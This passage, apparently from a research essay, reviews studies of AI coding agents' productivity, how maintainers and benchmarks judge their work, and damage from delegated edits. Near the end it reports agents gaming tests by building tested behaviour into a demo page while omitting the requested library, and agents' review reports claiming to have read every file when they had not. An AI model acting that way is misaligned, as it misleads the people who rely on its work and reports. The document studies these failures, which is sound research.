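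Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: over-optimism, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size and complexity, the AI's unreliability, and unwritten knowledge about the code that the AI lacked. AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew well. One developer, new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change), estimated that AI saved three hours. This fits the advice to delegate what one cannot do well, but it is weak evidence about which tasks the developers should have done themselves. Comparing AI's effect on two halves of the tasks would take about four times as many tasks to match the precision of METR's overall estimate. At two hours per task, the developers' pay alone would rise from about $74,000 to almost $300,000. Becker and colleagues caution against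 relying on any single comparison of this kind.

### Felt speed and measured speed

After the trial, developers estimated that AI had cut their completion time by 20%, when it had actually increased it by 19%, a gap of 39 percentage points. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so they could tell long tasks from short ones but misjudged how AI would affect completion time. One likely reason is that a developer does each task only once and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. Experience alone may therefore do little to correct bad delegation habits.

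A year later, people reported much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

The speed-up from AI can differ from the value it adds because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose a researcher's usual work takes 30 hours by hand and 25 with AI. The researcher also uses AI to build, in one hour, a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand and that they would otherwise have skipped. In total, 50 hours of work took 26, a speed-up of 1.9. The speed-up on the usual work alone is 1.2. Both figures are correct, but only the second comes close to what a trial with a fixed task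 list measures.

METR doubts its survey's figures. Its own staff reported the smallest gains, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine published work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

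The same pattern appears in the wider literature. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that opinion-based findings are largely positive, while objective or statistically tested results include many more neutral and negative ones. The review counted 187 different indicators of productivity, of which a typical study uses five. Even "completion time" can mean a direct measurement, a percentage estimate, a rating on a scale or an answer in an interview. A claim that AI saved 30% of completion time therefore means little unless one knows how the time was measured or estimated, and by whom.

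### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR's second trial kept the design of the first. It had 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and younger. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026:

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
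|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include no change. METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex had spread during 2025, which changed who took part and which tasks they submitted, and made working time harder to interpret.

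The most serious problem was that developers withheld tasks. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 120 minutes by hand. With AI, six take 108 minutes and four take 30, which cuts the total by 36%, from 1,200 minutes to 768. If the developer submits only the first six, the measured saving is 10%. One participant described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI.

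The size of this bias depends on how well the developers could spot such tasks. If AI only felt faster on the tasks they held back, the bias is smaller than they believed. But a tenfold difference is hard to imagine where there is none, so METR's view that the trial understates the time saved seems right. The withheld tasks are also the easiest ones to decide to delegate, so the trial's average comes from the more doubtful cases and is a poor guide to a developer's whole week.

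Some developers refused to take part, which removes the people who expect the most from AI and biases the result in the same direction. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. For example, suppose a developer values an hour at $100 and a task takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If the task is assigned to be done without AI, the 18 extra hours leave the developer $900 better off at the old rate and $900 worse off at the new one. The pay cut also makes the two trials harder to compare, since the change from +19% to −18% reflects both better tools and a different selection of tasks and people.

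Developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If nine tasks without AI take two hours each and the developer abandons a tenth that would have taken ten hours, the measured average without AI is 2 hours instead of 2.8. If tasks with AI also average two hours, the measured saving is zero when the real saving is 29%.

Running several agents at once can distort measured completion times. Suppose each of two tasks takes 80 minutes by hand. With an agent, each takes 15 minutes of prompting, 60 minutes of agent work and 15 minutes of review, or 90 minutes from start to finish. A developer who starts the second task while the first agent is running finishes both in 105 minutes, 60 of them hands-on.

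| Way of counting | With agents | By hand | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to finish of each task, added up | 180 | 160 | +12.5% |
| Start of the first task to end of the second | 105 | 160 | −34% |
| Hands-on time only | 60 | 160 | −62.5% |

A developer who reports a task's total elapsed time makes AI look slower than it is. One who reports only hands-on time may make it look faster, because the gaps between prompting and reviewing are often too short or too broken up for other work. Some participants told METR that they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. When developers run several agents at once, the working day is a better unit of measurement than the single task.

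Two further problems could bias the results in either direction. Some developers said they attempted different kinds of task with agents, and some said the finished work differed in code quality, documentation or tests. Comparing completion times would miss any benefit from better tests and any extra work that worse code causes later.

### When someone else has to extend the code

METR stops timing once a developer has made the changes a reviewer asked for. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens afterwards by giving finished code to new developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, either with AI or without. In the second, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI, not knowing who had written it. Across both phases, 95% of the 151 participants were professional developers.

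In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% shorter with AI. The researchers did not randomise this phase but gave AI to people who already liked working with it, and that group included more Java beginners. In the second phase, which was randomised, developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend code from the AI group and 173 minutes to extend the rest. The interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI group's code. There was also no significant difference in test coverage, an automatic code-quality score or how productive people felt.

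This is reassuring, but the experiment could have missed substantial effects. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase to detect a medium-sized effect, but they had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting one. About half of all participants worked with interruptions, so the researchers replaced many recorded times with the participants' own estimates. Only code that passed the acceptance tests went on to the second phase, which removed the worst work of both groups. Each solution went through at most one round of later changes, but a few extra minutes per change could add up over years.

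The experiment took place in late 2024, when AI assistants mostly completed code or answered questions, and no one in the first phase gave the whole task to an autonomous agent. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) introduces a different test, CodeThread, in which an agent builds on a pull request from either another agent or a person. Its results suggest that agents' code takes more work to maintain, and that this extra work compounds as others reuse or extend the code. Because an agent does the second step, researchers can repeat the comparison many times, but what slows an agent down may not slow a person down.

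In many projects, the person who delegates the code later has to extend it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, studied this situation with 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some were randomly assigned an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code and spent up to 20 minutes extending it with only the chatbot's help.

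The agent users finished the first task faster and met more of its requirements. They scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, and they did not do much better on the extension, although they started it with better code. Among students whose first websites were equally good, the agent users did worse at extending them. This comparison is less reliable because the agent itself affects how good the first website is. An agent user with a mediocre website may be a weaker programmer than a chatbot user with a website of the same quality, even after the researchers adjusted for a quiz on web development.

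Students who knew more about web development built better websites with the chatbot, but nearly everyone did well with the agent. In both groups, students who knew more also understood their code better. Website quality alone therefore doesn't show which students using the agent could review or repair the code. The researchers hadn't told the students that they would later have to explain and extend their code, which may have encouraged light review. A developer who expects to maintain a password reset for years has more reason to read the code.

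### Designs that still work

After its second trial, METR lists six options for further research: shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay; data on how developers already use AI; better questionnaires; experiments with fixed tasks; tests of agents working alone; and randomising developers instead of tasks. Three of these still randomise who works with AI, and each fixes some of the second trial's problems but creates others.

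Fixed tasks prevent people from withholding the ones on which AI helps most, and they let researchers measure completion time precisely. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), ten experienced developers added a series of features to an existing web application with GitHub Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Timing started when a developer had read the instructions and was ready, and stopped when all the required tests passed. Nobody could start the next task before then, and developers could run the tests but not read them. Everyone had AI, so the study can't show whether AI saved time, but a trial could add a group without it. However, fixed tasks require researchers to choose code that participants don't know. METR's first trial suggests that this favours AI, since AI slowed developers most on the kinds of task they knew best.

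Randomising developers lets each person work in their own way for weeks, run several agents at once and choose tasks that suit their tools. Researchers could then compare what people produce in a working day. However, fewer people would agree to spend weeks without AI, and differences in skill between developers make the comparison noisy. With 75 developers, the second phase of *Echoes of AI* could reliably detect only a large effect.

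A short, well-paid trial with developers' own tasks stays closest to METR's original question. Developers who know they will be without AI for only a few days may submit tasks they would otherwise hold back. But a short trial will miss faults that surface weeks later.

Outside events sometimes approximate random assignment. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses a 19-day suspension of Fable 5, an Anthropic model that developers had been using in Claude Code, along with five model upgrades. Developers did not choose when these happened, so their enthusiasm for AI can't explain the timing. Gains of 5 to 18 points on coding benchmarks did not show up in the amount of work developers kept. However, the study compares stronger models with weaker ones, so it can't show what AI adds over working by hand, and it measures work kept rather than completion time.

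Data on developers who choose to adopt agents avoid the problem of refusals, but without random assignment, the groups being compared may already differ. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) studies software projects that took up coding agents and finds that those with earlier AI use were more popular and more active than those without. A simple comparison between them would therefore mix the effects of agents with differences between the projects. METR (2026) is also exploring automated analysis of agent transcripts, which would show what people delegate but not how long they would have taken to do the work themselves.

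Even if carried out perfectly, these designs would measure only whether having AI saves time. To test delegation decisions, researchers could ask developers to split each task into subtasks and mark the ones they would hand over, then randomly assign each subtask to the developer or the agent. If the developers' judgement was good, using the agent would save time on the subtasks they had marked and lose time on the others. Because the subtasks depend on each other, the researchers would have to measure the time for the whole task, including later repairs.

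Developers would probably withhold tasks from such a trial too, as they did from METR's. Weighting the randomisation towards the developer's own plan would make this less likely. If each subtask had an 80% chance of being done as the developer planned, the trial would need about 1.6 times as many subtasks as one with even odds for the same precision, but developers would run a much smaller risk of spending 20 hours on something an agent could do in two.

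## Tests, maintainers and partial credit

In a randomised trial, the developer keeps working until the result is acceptable, and the time this takes shows how useful the agent's draft was. Researchers who have only the draft need another way to judge it. Most coding benchmarks run automated tests, which check whether the new code behaves as it should, and count a task as solved if every test passes. But a pull request that passes can need more work to finish than one that fails.

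### Working code that nobody could merge

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with a close reading of an agent's work on 18 tasks from METR's first trial. Fifteen came from a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code and three from a Python testing tool with 100,000. The original developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per task, averaging 1.3 hours. METR gave each task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple agent program and ran the original developer's tests, which the agent never saw. METR threw out runs in which the agent had found the original solution online.

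The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read one pull request for each of 15 tasks and asked whether a maintainer could merge it without substantial extra work. None of the 15 met that standard, including the four that had passed the tests. The reviewers sorted the problems into five types:

| Problem | Pull requests that failed the tests (11) | Pull requests that passed (4) |
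|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other weaknesses, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

Two tasks needed no documentation. Every pull request had at least three of the five problems, and three pull requests had all five. The core function was usually right in the code that passed, but the other problems were common in both passing and failing code.

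METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of these pull requests mergeable, and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. This implies an average of about 48 minutes for the other eleven. The original work took 78 minutes on average, so even a draft that failed the tests may have saved about half an hour of writing, though a pass-or-fail score gives it no credit.

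In three examples that METR describes in detail, test results were a poor guide to the remaining work. One pull request passed every test but had four of the five problems, partly because the agent had written longer code than necessary and ignored an existing function. METR put the repair at 15 minutes. Another failed two tests and had three problems, and METR put its repair at 20 minutes. A third had working core code and also three problems, but needed 30 minutes. Neither the test results nor the number of problems ranks the three correctly by repair time.

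The estimates are rough. METR's staff, not the original developers, made them by comparing the agent's version with the human one, and the figure of 26 minutes comes from only four pull requests. Both projects are large and require more documentation and testing than most, so the same code might be acceptable elsewhere. METR used a basic agent program and a model from early 2025, and it expects that better tools or prompts would close part of the gap. Still, the extra work on code that already functions makes the slowdown in METR's trial less surprising.

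### What maintainers accept

In a larger METR study from March 2026, four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks built from changes that open-source projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each pull request. They decided whether to accept it, gave their main reason if they did not, and rated its progress towards being mergeable from 0 to 100%.

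The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged in the past, and accepted only 68% of them. If they reject almost a third of the work that once met the standard, some of their rejections of AI work must also come from inconsistent judgement or unusual conditions. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68:

$$\text{adjusted acceptance rate}=\frac{\text{share of the model's changes that maintainers accept}}{0.68}$$

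A model whose changes maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the share of changes that passed the tests, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. These gaps imply that, averaged over the models, about 58% of attempts passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

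The division assumes that a change worth merging has a 68% chance of acceptance, whoever wrote it, and that maintainers never accept a change that is not worth merging. If they sometimes do, the adjusted rate is too high and the true gap is larger. The 68% also comes from only 47 changes, and METR's margin of error does not include the resulting uncertainty. By chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points.

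Most of the human changes that maintainers rejected were not bad. On average, maintainers rated the human changes about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher. Reviewers seem to agree roughly on how good a change is but disagree about whether its last few faults should block it. Some rejections may also come from the set-up, since the maintainers were working with old versions of the projects and could not run the usual automatic checks.

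METR therefore repeated the comparison with a lower standard, counting a change as good enough if it passed the tests and the maintainer rated it more than 80% done. The unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points. If every accepted change also met the lower standard, about a third of the changes that passed the tests but failed the review were nearly finished. Maintainers thought the others needed more than minor fixes. Some had poor style, broke other parts of the project, or did not solve the problem.

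The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so the variation could reflect how strict those individuals were. But anyone who delegates work to an agent faces the same uncertainty when somebody else decides whether to accept it.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it has a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are extrapolations, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

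METR favored the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which were one of the most common problems in the 2025 check. But it also put them at a disadvantage by giving each agent a single attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't produce mergeable code. For delegation, the single attempt fairly represents the first result, and improving it takes someone's time to write comments.

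### Tests that reject correct work

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. To check this, it showed maintainers 31 failing changes covering 27 tasks, and they accepted one on only one task. The sample is small and not random, so the true rate could be as high as about 19%. Even at that rate, counting those changes as acceptable would narrow the unadjusted gap by only about eight points.

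Wrong rejections seem to be much more common on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that asks for longer and more realistic changes than SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken.

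OpenAI first used an automatic filter, which flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and studied failed attempts for these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. The researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the number of broken tasks could be higher.

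The tasks were broken in four ways. Some tests required details the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular way of building the feature, and so rejected correct work. Some instructions left out requirements that the tests enforced and nobody could reasonably have guessed. Other instructions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests checked too little, so an incomplete change could pass. The engineers found this last problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-assisted review found it in 4.1%.

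Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. In some of these cases the tests were too lax, and in others the model may have matched an unstated detail by luck or from memory. Errors in both directions can cancel out in an average score, but not in a verdict on one delegated task. A developer would look like a bad delegator if a broken test rejected the agent's correct but unexpected solution, and like a good one if it passed half-finished work.

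### Points on a checklist

Partial credit avoids the single verdict by dividing the work into requirements and giving points for each one. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company with 175 tasks, from compiling a program to filling in a tax form. Each task has checkpoints worth a set number of points, and the score is

$$S_{\text{partial}}=0.5\times\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}}+0.5\times S_{\text{full}}$$

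where S<sub>full</sub> is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. In one task, worth eight points, an agent has to tidy up a team's task list, notify colleagues, run a report on the code, share a summary and revise it after comments from a manager. An agent that does the first two parts and half of the third earns four points. Its score is 25%, because half of the total is reserved for complete success.

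The best model that Xu and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. These figures imply that it earned about 26% of the points on the tasks it failed.

The points are supposed to reflect how much each checkpoint matters to the task, but some reflect difficulty. In a task to download, build and start a database server, the checkpoints are worth one, three and two points. Xu and colleagues explain that building is worth the most because it involves an awkward workaround. An agent can therefore earn four of the six points without starting the server, which was the purpose of the task.

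*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) breaks work down much further. Agents have to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, writing all the code themselves. Each paper's grading scheme is a tree, with the whole paper at the top, its main contributions below, and small requirements at the bottom that a judge marks as met or not. There are 8,316 of these requirements across the 20 papers. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. One of each paper's original researchers helped set the scheme, and the weights reflect a part's importance rather than its difficulty.

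The requirements come in three types: whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper. The table shows the share of each type that Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned on all 20 papers, and the share that the best of three human attempts earned on a subset of three papers. The last column shows how closely the AI judge agreed with human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random marking scores a little under 0.5.

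| Type of requirement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best human attempt | Judge's agreement (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code looks correct | 35.4% | 72.4% | 0.72 |
| Code ran | 1.8% | 20.4% | 0.82 |
| Results match | 0.7% | 8.9% | 0.94 |

Claude scored 21.0% overall. Nearly all of that came from code that looked right but produced no confirmed results, and the judge marked this type of requirement least reliably. Starace and colleagues say their scheme puts requirements in order but doesn't record exactly which depend on which. An agent can therefore earn points for the later steps of an experiment whose first step doesn't work.

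These scores are from early 2025, and newer agents earn more points without finishing many more jobs. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) has 93 tasks from fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. It reruns each submission from scratch and gives credit only for evidence that the rerun produces. The average scores of the ten combinations of model and agent program ranged from 27.5% to 59.1% of the points. A paper counts as fully reproduced above 90%. The best combination reached this on 13 tasks, and no combination reached it on 71 of the 93. Agents often set up and ran the experiment but failed to show that the result supported the paper's claim.

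A complete checklist doesn't guarantee a working result either. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026), one language model writes a checklist for each task from its instructions and official tests, and another marks each item using the record of the agent's work. In one run, the agent met all nine items, but the file it saved failed the official test. The method adds the official result as a tenth item, so the failed run scores 0.900.

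Across 4,455 runs, the checklist score separated passing from failing runs slightly better than a model's overall rating. A randomly chosen passing run has a higher checklist score than a randomly chosen failing run about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for the overall rating, counting ties as half. The checklist also agreed more closely with people's judgements of progress on 96 runs. Its main use is finding changes that a pass-or-fail test misses. Qin and colleagues compared runs with and without written guidance for the agent. In 879 pairs, the guidance did not change whether the run passed, but the checklist score rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of them and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%.

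### When 80% of the points leaves most of the work

The password reset from the formal models takes 150 minutes by hand: 60 for the design, 50 for the link code and 40 for the page. Suppose a checklist gives two points for each of five requirements. Four concern the page and take ten minutes each: a form for the email address, a form for the new password, a confirmation message, and a layout that matches the rest of the site. The fifth is a link that works once and then expires.

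Two agents each meet four of the five requirements. The first builds the whole page, but its links never expire and anyone with access to the database can read them, so the developer has to redo the design and the link code. The second gets everything right except the layout.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Score with half reserved for full completion | 40% | 40% |
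| Score if points follow minutes by hand | 27% | 93% |
| Minutes left | 110 of 150 | 10 of 150 |

The first agent has 80% of the points but has left 73% of the work undone. Reserving half of the score for full completion, as TheAgentCompany does, lowers both agents' scores equally and doesn't separate them.

Another remedy is to mark some requirements as critical. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, divides its checklist items into critical and non-critical ones and applies a gate before averaging. If the link is critical and missing it sets the score to zero, then the first agent gets nothing while the second keeps most of its credit. This rule is good for deciding whether to release the feature, but less good for judging what the first agent contributed, because the page is finished and the developer can keep it.

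Weighting the points by the minutes each requirement takes to do by hand gives a fair result here, but only because the requirements don't affect one another. Suppose the first agent had earned points for storing the links safely, but its storage couldn't record when a link was used. The developer would have to redo the storage. Weights fixed in advance can't account for this, because the time needed to fix the work depends on what the agent built.

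### Progress ratings and minutes left

A person rating how complete a piece of work is, as METR's maintainers did, can take such connections into account. The rating also covers faults that nobody thought to put on a checklist, and giving it takes only a moment once the review is done. But "90% complete" doesn't specify how much work remains. The human changes in the maintainer study averaged about 17 lines of code, while those in METR's 2025 check averaged over 500, so the last 10% could mean a quick edit in one and an hour's work in the other. Raters may also define progress differently, for example as the share of features present or the share of effort spent.

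Asking how many minutes of human work remain before the result is acceptable avoids both problems. The answer is in the same unit as the formal models, and it supplies the repair time that GDPval did not measure. In METR's 2025 check, every pull request needed repair, so with P as the time to write the request, V as the review time and 42 minutes as the average repair, delegating would save time if

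$$P+V+42<78$$

Delegating would save time only if the developer spent less than 36 minutes on the request and the review together. METR's estimate covers changing the code, and reading the code closely enough to know what to change could take much of those 36 minutes. If the developer discarded every draft that wasn't mergeable and started again, as in GDPval's model, delegating would always lose time, because none of the 15 drafts was mergeable.

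The developer can also use minutes left to decide whether to repair a draft that fails the tests or start over. Repairing it would take about 48 minutes on average and starting over would take 78, so repair is quicker unless understanding the draft takes more than half an hour. The developer will choose whichever takes less time, so minutes left never exceed the time to do the work by hand.

The agent can often make the repairs itself. METR points out that many of the faults were individually easy to fix, for instance by telling the agent that it had forgotten the documentation. A person might need 15 minutes to write a missing page of documentation, but only one minute to ask the agent for it, plus the time to read the result. Researchers should therefore ask how many minutes of human work remain when the agent is still available, as it is for people who delegate.

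Minutes left is the best of the three forms for judging delegation, especially if the reviewer gives a figure for each subtask. The first agent's password reset leaves 0 minutes of work on the page and 110 on the design and the link code. The developer was right to hand over the page but, judging by this one result, would have done better to write the rest themselves. A total score of 80% doesn't show this. A checklist is still useful for finding which parts are unfinished, and for comparing versions of an agent over thousands of runs, where nobody could estimate the repairs by hand.

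Estimates of the minutes needed to repair a change also have weaknesses. A maintainer who knows the project will repair the change faster than a newcomer, and a strict project will require more repairs than a lax one, so each estimate applies only to a particular person and standard. People may also guess badly, and the estimate leaves out any faults the reviewer misses.

Researchers could replace the guesses with measurements by randomly assigning maintainers to finish an agent's draft or do the same task from scratch, and timing the work until another maintainer accepts the result. METR mentions a similar study as a possible next step, comparing how long agents and people take to produce a finished change. Unlike the developers in METR's trials, these maintainers would not choose which tasks to delegate, so the comparison would measure the drafts' value separately from anyone's skill at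 delegating.

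## Defects the delegator does not see

An estimate of how many minutes of work a draft still needs covers only the faults the reviewer found. If the reviewer finds none, the developer accepts the work and the delegation looks perfect, even if the work is faulty. In the formal models, a missed fault can make delegating the wrong choice. Judging a delegation therefore requires a way to find faults the delegator overlooked.

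*Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested* describes an experiment in which two coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had to rebuild a data table from one web framework in another, as a library that other programs could reuse. The researchers scored the results with 222 browser tests. When the agents could use the tests while working, their scores were nearly perfect, but the tested behaviour was in a demonstration page and the library was unused or missing. Without the tests, the agents delivered an unfinished library, and their scores reflected this. A user who judged by the score would accept the first result, then find nothing to reuse when they needed the table in another program.

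### Damage from repeated edits

An agent can also damage something else while doing what the user asked. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with the DELEGATE-52 benchmark, which has 310 work environments from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), five to ten editing tasks, and some related documents that the tasks don't need.

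Every editing task has an inverse. In one environment, the model splits an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each category of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one in date order. A model that did both steps perfectly would return the original, so any difference is damage. With s as the original document and ŝ<sub>k/2</sub> as the document after k interactions, or k/2 round trips, the score is

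$$RS@k=\mathrm{sim}(s,\hat s_{k/2})$$

The function sim is written separately for each field and ignores harmless differences. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg does not. Because the original serves as the answer key, nobody has to write a correct solution for each task.

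Laban and colleagues ran 19 models through ten consecutive round trips (20 interactions). On average, the documents lost 50% of their score, or about 25% with the three best models. The table shows six of the models. A critical failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
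| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The 19 models rank almost the same after two interactions as after 20 (the rank correlation, worked out from the paper's scores, is 0.97). A short test is therefore good at telling weak models from strong ones, but bad at telling similar models apart and at predicting how much damage a user should expect. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, for example, start level and end 16 points apart. The paper points to such pairs and concludes that performance after two interactions does not predict performance after 20, which is too strong as a statement about all 19 models. If GPT-5.4 had kept losing 5.7% of the remaining score in each round trip, as it did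 in the first, it would have ended at about 56 rather than the actual 71.5. One possible reason its losses slowed is that most environments had fewer than ten tasks, so the later round trips repeated earlier ones.

Critical failures account for about 80% of the total loss. In the other round trips, the models returned the document almost intact. With GPT-5.4, 13.9% of runs had a critical failure in the first two interactions and 55.2% had one within 20, so 48% of the runs that had no critical failure in the first two interactions had one by the 20th. Someone who tries an agent on two edits, finds both fine and stops checking therefore takes a considerable risk. VentureBeat concludes that people should review such work as it goes along and not only at the end.

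Whether a reviewer notices damage also depends on what kind it is. The weaker models mostly deleted content, which leaves a shorter document, while the strongest mostly kept the content but introduced errors into it. Having another model check for damage only partly solves the problem. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how well documents matched their originals, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the benchmark's scores, and 0.47 among documents of similar length.

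The damage depended heavily on the field and the size of the document. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98 after 20 interactions, which the paper counts as ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that threshold in only 11 of the 52 fields. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 with 1,000-token documents and 59.9 with 10,000-token documents.

In the main experiment the models had no tools and wrote out the edited documents in full, so they were not agents in the usual sense. Four OpenAI models scored about six points lower on average when given a basic program that let them read and write files and run code. After the paper drew attention, its authors wrote in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* that this set-up does not represent finished products, which can add checks and specialised tools. They call the benchmark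 a stress test and say it does not measure overall capability, task success or user outcomes.

The score doesn't measure whether the model completed the task. A model that makes only some of the requested changes has fewer to reverse and can score well. Laban and colleagues had a model classify 12,409 editing steps and found that 16.7% attempted only part of the instruction. A low score can result from damage done by either the edit or its reversal, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Editing tasks must also be reversible, which excludes work such as improving the style of a report. The score therefore measures how well the rest of a document survives delegation, but a user also needs to know whether the requested change is right.

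Newer models probably do less damage. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5. Laban told VentureBeat that models would soon reach the top of the scale if this continued, but that companies' own documents would still need specialised tools. He added that a company could run the same test on its own work if it had reversible tasks, a program to parse its documents and a function to compare them.

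Other 2026 benchmarks test preservation. *DocOps* (2026) reports that agents do substantially worse as document tasks require them to track more steps and preserve more of the file's structure. *WordInferBench* (2026), which covers newer models such as GPT-5.5, scores the requested change to a Word document separately from the preservation of everything else. A person can check preservation with little effort by having a program list every change outside the part they asked the agent to edit.

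### Reviews that agents did not finish

Delegators often hand over the checking as well, in which case a hidden defect can be a fault that the agent should have found. They usually see only the agent's report of its review. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared such reports with records of what the agents had opened.

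Researchers gave twelve models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service (100 files) or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files). Each agent had to write a one-page brief and explain how it had scoped its review. Before the runs, the researchers planted one to four defects in each collection and recorded every line a reader would need to identify each defect. Each collection fit in the models' context windows. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of them.

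A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else in the collection. Even so, agents left files unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A judge model then checked whether the report from each of those runs disclosed the unopened files.

| Files opened | What the report said | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Some | Admitted the gap | 152 | 367 of 478 (77%) |
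| Some | Did not mention the gap | 213 | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Some | Claimed to have read everything | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |

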